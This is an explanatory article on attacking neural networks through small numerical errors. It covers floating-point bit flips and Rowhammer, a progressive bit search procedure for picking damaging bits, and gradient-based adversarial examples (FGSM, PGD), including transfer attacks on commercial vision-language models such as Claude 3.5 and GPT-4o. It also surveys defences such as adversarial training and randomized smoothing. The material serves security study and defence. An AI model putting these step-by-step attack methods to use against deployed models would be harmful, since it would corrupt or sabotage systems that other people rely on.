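# Corrupting an AI model's computations with small numerical errors: attacks, evidence and defences

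## What does it mean to corrupt a model's computation with a small error?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by multiplying and adding stored numbers. Training sets those numbers, and the finished network repeats the same arithmetic for every input. If one stored number changes, or one multiplication goes wrong, the output may change. Researchers in machine learning security study how small such an error can be and still do serious damage, and who could cause it. Some of these errors are deliberate attacks, while others come from faulty hardware or from the rounding that every computer does.

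### The arithmetic inside a network

A network's weights are numbers, fixed by training, that it multiplies its inputs by. For example, a network with two weights, 0.75 and −0.5, turns the inputs 2 and 1 into 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Any intermediate value that a network computes while processing an input is called an activation. In this small network, the only sum is also the output.

Suppose the right answer was 2. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and a common choice is the squared difference, which here is (1 − 2)² = 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as some other number changes. For the first weight it is −4, so raising that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.04. For the second weight it is −2. Training moves each weight a short way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.95 and −0.4, the output rises to 1.5 and the loss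 drops to 0.25. Inputs have gradients too (here −1.5 and 1). An attacker can use the same gradients to find which change makes the loss grow fastest.

A large model multiplies and adds matrices. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, write the step as C = AW + B, where A holds activations, W holds weights and B holds biases, which are stored constants added to the product. A model has tens to thousands of such layers, and a matrix can have thousands of rows and columns. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer's output feeds the next, so an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, where it may shrink or grow.

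### Where an error can enter

There are five places, and the two-weight network is enough to show each of them. Its correct output, for the inputs above, is 1.

- The input. If the 2 becomes 1.9, the output falls to 0.925. An input that somebody has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong is an adversarial example.
- The stored weights. If a memory cell holding part of the 0.75 changes, the network uses the wrong weight. Rowhammer, a memory flaw in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows, is the best-known way to cause this.
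- The arithmetic itself. All the stored numbers are right, but the processor returns 1.4 for 0.75 × 2, and the output is 0.9. Engineers speak of silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting any error.
- The software that rounds or compiles the model. Developers often store weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid, which is quantization. One 4-bit format has no 0.75, only 0.5 and 1. If the weight becomes 1, the output becomes 1.5.
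- The updates made in training. If the first weight's gradient arrives with the wrong sign, that weight moves to 0.55 instead of 0.95, and all later training starts from the wrong place.

The five differ in how long the damage lasts. A changed input spoils one answer, while a changed weight affects every answer that depends on it until somebody reloads the model. Reloading does not help if the error came from the rounding software or from training, because the saved file then contains the error.

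### What defines an attacker

Papers in this field describe an attacker by access, knowledge and goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in much the same way. White-box attackers know the model's architecture and weights, and NIST's definition adds the training data. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about the model and can at most send queries, while gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST also groups attacks by whether their goal is to compromise the availability of a service, the integrity of its outputs or privacy.

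NIST's list of capabilities includes control over test inputs, model parameters, source code and training data, which covers much of what is described above. It omits hardware faults, such as a flipped memory cell or a faulty multiplier, because NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity. Papers on bit flips (a stored 0 becoming 1, or the reverse) therefore set out their own assumptions, which vary more than the shared name "bit-flip attack" suggests.

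*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a targeted attack. A white-box attacker on the same machine as a language model wants it to give a chosen false answer to chosen questions and to answer everything else as before. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker wants to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. This attacker also shares the victim's machine but knows only the model's structure and has no access to its weights, gradients or data. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants the model to give sensible but much longer answers, so that the customer pays more.

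White-box knowledge is a modest assumption for openly released models because, as *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) points out, the attacker can download the weights and do the searching offline. It is a far stronger assumption when the developer keeps the weights private, so results that rely on it carry over less easily to those models.

These definitions apply to any kind of attacker. An attack that works for one attacker works for any other with the same access, knowledge and goal, whether that is a criminal, an automated program or another AI system. The definitions don't establish whether any real attacker has that combination.

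### How a computer stores a number

Most models store their weights as floating-point numbers, which are a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has three fields. The sign bit makes it positive or negative, the exponent bits set its scale as a power of two, and the mantissa bits supply its digits. For ordinary values the formula is

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

where this "bias" is a fixed offset that allows for negative powers, and has nothing to do with the biases of a network. The 16-bit format FP16 has 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, with an offset of 15. The 32-bit format FP32 has 1, 8 and 23, with an offset of 127. BF16, which *ZipCCL* (2026) describes as the most common format in the training of large language models, keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to 7.

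The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so in FP16 its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. The table shows, for each field, how flipping one bit changes the weight and the output of the two-weight network.

| Bit that flips (FP16) | 0.75 becomes | Output, originally 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | −2 |
| Highest exponent bit | 49,152 | 98,303.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.7505 | about 1.001 |

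The second of these outputs is too large for FP16, whose largest finite number is 65,504. Hardware storing it in that format would record infinity.

According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), errors in the mantissa stay bounded, while flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0 at the lowest) multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^j). In FP16, those factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. In FP32 and BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit changes the value by a factor of 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

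The rule has an exception that some papers miss. Lemieux and Overton explain that an exponent field of all ones stands for infinity if the mantissa is zero, and otherwise for "not a number" (NaN), which marks the result of an invalid operation. In FP32 the number 1.5 has the exponent field 01111111. Flipping the highest of those bits makes the field all ones, and since the mantissa is not zero, the result is NaN. Lin and colleagues wrongly give it as about 3.1 × 10³⁸. Guo and colleagues write that the same flip in BF16 or FP32 leads to infinity, but that is true only of exactly 1 and −1. A weight between 0.5 and 1 becomes enormous but stays finite (0.75 turns into about 2.6 × 10³⁸), and a weight of 2 or more already has the highest bit set, so the flip shrinks it almost to zero.

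An error that produces a NaN tends to be easier to notice than one that produces a finite wrong number. Under the floating-point standard, any operation on a NaN gives another NaN, so the fault spreads, whereas a finite wrong number can pass for an ordinary result.

A bit flip has a milder effect on integers. INT8, a common format for quantized models, stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, and its top bit counts for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −123. A scale factor converts these integers into weights. With a scale factor of 0.15, 5 represents a weight of 0.75 and −123 represents −18.45. That is a serious error, but a single flip can't change an INT8 weight by more than 128 times the scale factor, and Guo and colleagues cite this limit as one reason INT8 models are harder to attack.

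### Rounding, and why the order of additions matters

No format can hold every number, so after each operation the hardware rounds to the nearest value it can store. The gaps between those values widen as the numbers grow. In FP32, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, and around 100,000,000 they are 8 apart.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result even when the hardware follows the rules of FP32 exactly. In FP32, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0. The inner sum in the second calculation should be −99,999,999, but FP32 can't represent that number, so the hardware rounds it back to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost.

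Matrix multiplication consists largely of long sums, and the software that serves a model does not always add them up in the same order, so the results can differ slightly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several causes, including the choice of multiplication routine, the size of the blocks it divides the matrices into, and the way several chips combine their partial results. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the differences usually amount to a few units in the last digit, and most of the time they do not affect the output because the same token (a word or piece of a word) still has the highest score. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. The model then writes a different token, and the rest of the text can change as a result.

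People who use language models encounter the effects of such errors even without an attacker. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company concludes that the main cause is the load on the server, which changes how many requests it processes together and therefore the arithmetic. This differs from a common explanation, that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order.

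Two runs of the same model may give different results even if nobody has tampered with either. Anyone who checks one run against another must either control the order of every addition or allow a tolerance, meaning a maximum difference that the check accepts. A deliberate error smaller than the tolerance will pass the check.

### Two senses of "small"

An error can be small because it changes few bits or because it changes the numbers only slightly. An error that is small in one sense can easily be large in the other. The flip that turned 0.75 into 49,152 changed only one bit, but it multiplied the weight by 65,536. An adversarial example often changes thousands of pixels, each by very little.

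An error can be small in the number of bits it changes, as in the best-known early result on bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched for the most damaging bits in ResNet-18, an image recognition network with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 bits chosen this way reduced the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point, so the damage depended on which bits were flipped.

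The same number of bit flips can also cause errors of very different sizes. Quantized image networks usually store their weights as 8-bit integers but their biases as 32-bit integers, and a flip can change a 32-bit number by much more. Abumandour and colleagues compared one random flip in a typical 32-bit bias tensor (a block of stored numbers) with one in a typical 8-bit weight tensor. Across six networks, the expected squared change in the output scores was 65 to 12,000 times larger for the bias. The limit on how far a flip can change an INT8 weight therefore does not apply to every number in an "INT8 model".

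The distinction also determines how well the gradient predicts the effect of a bit flip. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a change estimates the effect on the loss, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a bit flip can cause a very large one. For the lowest mantissa bit of 0.75, the estimate is a fall of 0.00195, which matches the actual fall. For the highest exponent bit, it is a fall of roughly 197,000, which is impossible because a squared error cannot go below zero. The loss actually rises to about 9.7 billion.

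How small an error is, in either sense, does not determine how much harm it does. Lemieux and Overton give a toy network of 13 stored numbers that takes a whole number from 0 to 15 and reports whether it belongs to the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13). Trained in FP32, the network gets all 16 cases right. It also gets them all right with a second set of values that fits a 4-bit format, in which, for instance, 2.661 becomes 1. This works because the second set is roughly the first one rescaled, which preserves the proportions that determine the answer. Flipping the lowest bit of the constant that the 4-bit network adds at the end changes that constant from 1 to 1.5, and the network then wrongly accepts 4, 7, 9, 10 and 12. Flipping the constant's sign instead makes the network reject every number.

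*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reported that a single sign flip cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, by 99.4%. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong et al., 2019) had concluded that sign flips could not cause severe damage, because they change a weight much less than exponent flips do.

An attack can be small both in the number of bits it flips and in how much it changes each weight. Guo and colleagues allow only flips that keep a weight within the existing range of its layer. In their main experiments, between 3 and 14 flips were enough to make three language models give the chosen false answers.

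## Why can a small change to the input change the answer?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choice. They used an optimisation routine to minimise both the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, adjusting the balance between the two until the label changed. AlexNet then labelled a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

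Random noise does far less harm than changes chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misread every digit. With random noise at a standard deviation of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

The perturbations also worked on networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into halves and trained a separate network on each. Perturbations built for one network, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused the other to misclassify 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. An attacker who can't inspect a model can therefore build perturbations on a substitute, and some of them may also work on the target.

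Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary images, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), this idea lost support after later work found that adversarial examples fill whole regions rather than isolated points.

### The linear explanation

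Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that nothing so exotic is needed. Take a model that computes one score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input i by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ. That movement is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. Over all inputs, the score moves by

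ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total grows with n.

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each input moves the score by only 0.001, but when the signs are aligned the total is 10. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundred times less. The ratio between the two is √n for n inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000. Random noise is therefore a poor attack, while an attacker who aligns the signs can move the score a long way if the image has many pixels.

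A purely linear model should therefore be vulnerable too, and it is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised it to 99%. (That is a large shift on a scale from 0 to 1, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.)

Deep networks are not linear, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. For example, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves positive numbers unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that a perturbation calculated as if a network were linear would still change its answer. Such a perturbation changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep image network, at ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

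### What linearity leaves out

Whether a change of 10 matters depends on the size of the original score. Suppose the 10,000 inputs each have a size of about 1 and signs unrelated to the weights. The original score is typically around 10, so the attack can cancel it. If every input instead matched the sign of its weight, the score would be 1,000, and a change of 10 would alter it by only 1%. The argument therefore works only if ordinary images line up poorly with the weights, and linearity alone doesn't explain why training should produce such weights.

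Deep networks are also not linear all the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a straight line. It found more non-linearity in the attack direction than in random ones, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version of that explanation, in which both images lie in the same linear piece. The argument that many small contributions add up could still hold, because neighbouring pieces may slope in similar directions.

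Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this sensitivity through features of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each image. Some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so a network learns these along with the ones people notice.

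They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They gave each training image a wrong label and added a slight perturbation that made an existing network agree with that label. To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled picture, such as a dog marked "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently misleading. The new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that really do go with the classes named in the wrong labels.

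This theory explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. It doesn't explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built some that exploit no such pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the theory more broadly, arguing that if fragile patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. The experiment with wrong labels is still hard to explain if every perturbation is a meaningless accident. The two theories also address different questions, since one concerns which patterns a network relies on and the other concerns how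 thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one.

### Finding the perturbation

A deep network has no single list of weights to align with, so an attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the input, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker runs the network once, computes the gradient of L with respect to every input value, and moves each value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

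The two-weight network introduced earlier has weights 0.75 and −0.5. When its inputs are 2 and 1, the gradients of the loss with respect to those inputs are −1.5 and 1. Moving each input by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign changes the inputs to 1.9 and 1.1. The output falls by 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.125, from 1 to 0.875, and the loss rises from 1 to about 1.27.

One large step can miss if the loss curves along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

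xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. If any value is now more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π. (For an image, the attacker also keeps each pixel between black and white.)
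4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

To get a chosen wrong answer, the attacker uses gradients to change the input in a direction that lowers the loss for that answer. Attackers who target stored weights also use gradients, to rank which bits to flip.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much the method's result depends on its starting point. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were very similar. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments can't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that none of the runs reached.

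### How far an error can grow

A layer's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much it can amplify a difference. If two inputs to layer k differ by a vector r, its outputs differ by at most Lₖ times the length of r. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix and then replaces negative numbers with zero, Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Since each layer's output feeds the next, the limits multiply:

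‖change in output‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖change in input‖

If the product, L, were small enough, it would prove that a network has no adversarial examples of a given size. Suppose the correct label's score is higher than the next one by M. A change of length d in the list of scores narrows that gap by at most √2 · d, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. A perturbation of length r changes the list of scores by at most L · r, so no perturbation shorter than M / (√2 · L) can change the answer.

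Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can amplify a change to its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. For an image whose correct label scores 10 higher than any other, this guarantees an unchanged answer only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009, which is hundreds of times smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel.

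The product is so large because it assumes that every layer receives its worst possible input. For example, one layer might double its first number and halve its second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer can double a difference, so the product allows a factor of 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so together they leave every difference unchanged. Eight layers alternating in this way have a bound of 256 but a true factor of 1. Szegedy and colleagues therefore warn that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. They suggest penalising large bounds during training.

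The same calculation applies to errors that start inside a network. An error in the activations after AlexNet's fifth layer passes through only three more layers, with bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4, so it can grow by a factor of at most 50.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training process. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

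The inner part is an attack that searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss on each image. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the developer perturbs each batch with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. With seven attack steps per batch, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

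On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images whose colour values could each change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255 and still use it as the standard test. The training lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. The protection applies to the kind and size of perturbation used in training. On MNIST, where they trained with ε = 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit.

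Training against the one-step method takes less computation but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 8/255 scored 84.89% on unmodified images and 0% under a strong attack. At ε = 4/255, the same training gave 61.58% under attack. Mądry and colleagues attribute such failures to the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

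Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with every pixel shifted randomly up or down by ε, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The linear argument predicts that noise will help little, because random shifts largely cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult example.

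### Why many defences failed

Many proposed defences only made the attacker's gradient useless, so the usual attacks could no longer find the adversarial examples that still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major conference, and circumvented seven.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens, and an attacker who knows the defence can bypass each of them.

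- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient. If it rounds each pixel to a few levels, for instance, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can leave the rounding out when calculating the gradient and put it back when testing the result.
- The defence alters the input at random, so that each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages many of them.
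- The defence passes the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker takes the gradient of a simpler computation with a similar effect.

In tests by Mądry and colleagues, attacks that used the trained network's own gradients cut its accuracy to 45.8%, while attacks transferred from other networks left it at 64% or more. This is the expected pattern when gradients are not hidden. If the transferred attacks had been stronger, that would have suggested that the gradients were misleading.

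Researchers now mostly test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found them less robust than claimed, often by more than ten percentage points. The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of defence. One of the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under a 50-step gradient attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

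AutoAttack is a fixed test, so a good score doesn't show that a model would withstand an attack designed for that model. It is also so severe that nearly all image models without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). That study used milder attacks instead, partly because critics say AutoAttack changes images enough to make the tampering easy to detect.

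### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared ordinary models with 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark and limit on each value | Best ordinary model, unmodified images | Most robust model, unmodified images | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
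|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.12% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen far above its 2017 level of 45.8%, even though the newer figure comes from a harder test. An attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of the images. The latest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

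Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified images partly because ordinary models often use better architectures. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, the robust model was still less accurate, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts some loss of accuracy, because robust training stops a network from using fragile patterns that help on ordinary images. They also describe a dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss isn't inevitable for every dataset.

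*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined robust ImageNet classifiers and concluded that removing those patterns does not necessarily make a network sort images as people do.

### Guarantees from added noise

AutoAttack can show that a model is vulnerable but can't prove it safe. Randomized smoothing can provide such a proof, and it works for networks far too large for a useful Lipschitz bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the usual version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

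Suppose a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get that label. Then no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The reason is that a perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. A slightly shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original one, so the vote can't change much, whatever the network does. For p = 0.95, R is about 1.64σ.

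Smoothing reduces accuracy because the network has to classify noisy images. For one of the MNIST networks tested by Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest perturbation that changed the answer averaged 0.058 per pixel, or a length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. Covering perturbations that long with p = 0.95 would require a σ of about 1, the noise level at which only half the digits got the right label. Their networks had never trained on noise. Developers who use smoothing normally do train on it, which recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a larger guarantee still requires noisier images.

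This defence also takes more computation, because the defender can only estimate p by running the network many times. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ.

These guarantees are hard to compare with the benchmark scores above, because they limit the total length of a perturbation, while the benchmarks limit the change to each value. Changing every value of a typical ImageNet input by 4/255 gives a perturbation about 6.1 long, so a guarantee for a length of 1 does not cover it. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and attackers can sometimes exploit a computer's rounding to break the guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method beyond images to defend against attackers who change the labels of training data.

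### Models that take both images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in words. An encoder converts the image into activations, and an attacker can run projected gradient descent on that encoder much as on an image classifier. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for example, uses ε = 8/255 and 100 steps of size 1/255.

How well this works varies widely between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested an attack meant to make small models describe an image as an unrelated one, such as a military tank as an ambulance. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B with the larger perturbations, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every size tested. A low success rate under one attack could mean that the model is robust or that the attack suits it badly, as happened with the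 defences of 2018.

Attackers can't compute gradients for commercial models whose weights are private, so they rely on transfer attacks, which are developed on open models and then used on private ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) compared a new transfer attack with an earlier one on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. The new attack did more damage in 67% of decided comparisons for Claude 3.5 and 62% for GPT-4o, as judged by a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image. These percentages compare the two attacks and don't measure how often either succeeded. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. All of these are older models, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) includes somewhat newer targets, such as GPT-5 Mini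 and GPT-5 Nano.

Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly, because success can mean different things. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, a classification attack succeeds when a previously correct answer becomes wrong. For image captions, which have no single right answer, another model's output determines whether the attack counts as a success.

These models can also be trained adversarially. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) does this when training the image encoder and again when teaching the combined model to follow instructions about images.

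## Which stored bits matter most, and how are they found?

A large model has billions of stored bits, so an attacker who can flip only a few has to know which ones to choose. The difficulty depends largely on the format of the weights. Choosing is easy in 32-bit networks, which researchers studied first.

### One flip in a 32-bit network

In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues described an attack that changes a single bias. A network adds its biases regardless of the input, so a large enough bias on one output class makes the network choose that class every time. They assumed a white-box attacker and tested the attack in software.

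*Terminal Brain Damage* measured how common vulnerable weights are in 19 image networks. It counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removed more than 10% of the network's accuracy (for example, from 80% to below 72%). In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, the researchers tested every bit of every weight. Between 45% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable in seven of these networks, and 99% in the eighth.

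The same test on VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days. For the five largest networks, the researchers therefore flipped only the highest exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. Between 41% and 49% of those weights were vulnerable.

Almost all of the damage came from exponent bits that changed from 0 to 1, which makes a weight larger in magnitude. In the five networks where the researchers compared the two directions, no flip from 1 to 0 did serious harm. About half the weights were not vulnerable because they were negative. An enormous negative weight usually produces a large negative activation, which most of these networks replace with zero. The network where 99% of weights were vulnerable used an activation function that lets negative values through.

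Someone attacking a 32-bit network therefore hardly needs to search. In a test that flipped only one bit at a time, quantization seemed to remove the problem. An 8-bit version of one digit-recognition network had no vulnerable weights, compared with 49% in the 32-bit version.

### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues looked for combinations of flips that would break 8-bit networks. The 93 million bits of their ResNet-18 form about 4 million billion possible pairs, so nobody can test them all. Their method, progressive bit search, chooses one flip at a time:

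1. Run the network on a batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, without updating the weights.
2. In each layer, estimate the effect of each flip as the gradient times the change in the weight, and shortlist the flips with the largest estimated increase in loss.
3. Make the shortlisted flips in one layer, run the network again, record the loss and undo the flips. Do this for every layer.
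4. Keep the flip that gave the highest measured loss.
5. Start again with the damaged network, and stop when its accuracy is low enough or the allowed number of flips runs out.

If no single bit flip raises the loss, the attacker tries combinations of two or more, according to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023).

For example, an INT8 weight stored as 5 with a step (scale factor) of 0.01 represents 0.05. The table shows the estimate for each of its eight bits when the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is −0.5.

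| Value of the bit | 5 becomes | Change in the weight | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −123 | −1.28 | +0.64 |
| 64 | 69 | +0.64 | −0.32 |
| 32 | 37 | +0.32 | −0.16 |
| 16 | 21 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 13 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.01 | +0.005 |

Only three of the eight flips raise the estimated loss. Flipping the top bit raises it by 0.64, 128 times as much as flipping the lowest bit.

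Such estimates are reliable only for small changes, and flipping the top bit moves this weight from 0.05 to −1.23. A better estimate adds half the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) times the square of the change. If the curvature were 2, the estimate for the top bit would rise from 0.64 to about 2.28. The estimate for the bit worth 64 would go from −0.32 to +0.09, so a flip that seemed to help the network would harm it. The estimate for the lowest bit would hardly change. An attacker rarely knows the curvature, and even this correction fails for large enough changes, so the only reliable check is to make the flip and run the model.

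Each flip also changes the gradients of the other weights, so the attacker recomputes them in every round. The method is still greedy, because it never revisits an early choice to check whether a different one would have led to a better combination. The attack therefore needs at most as many flips as the method finds, and possibly fewer.

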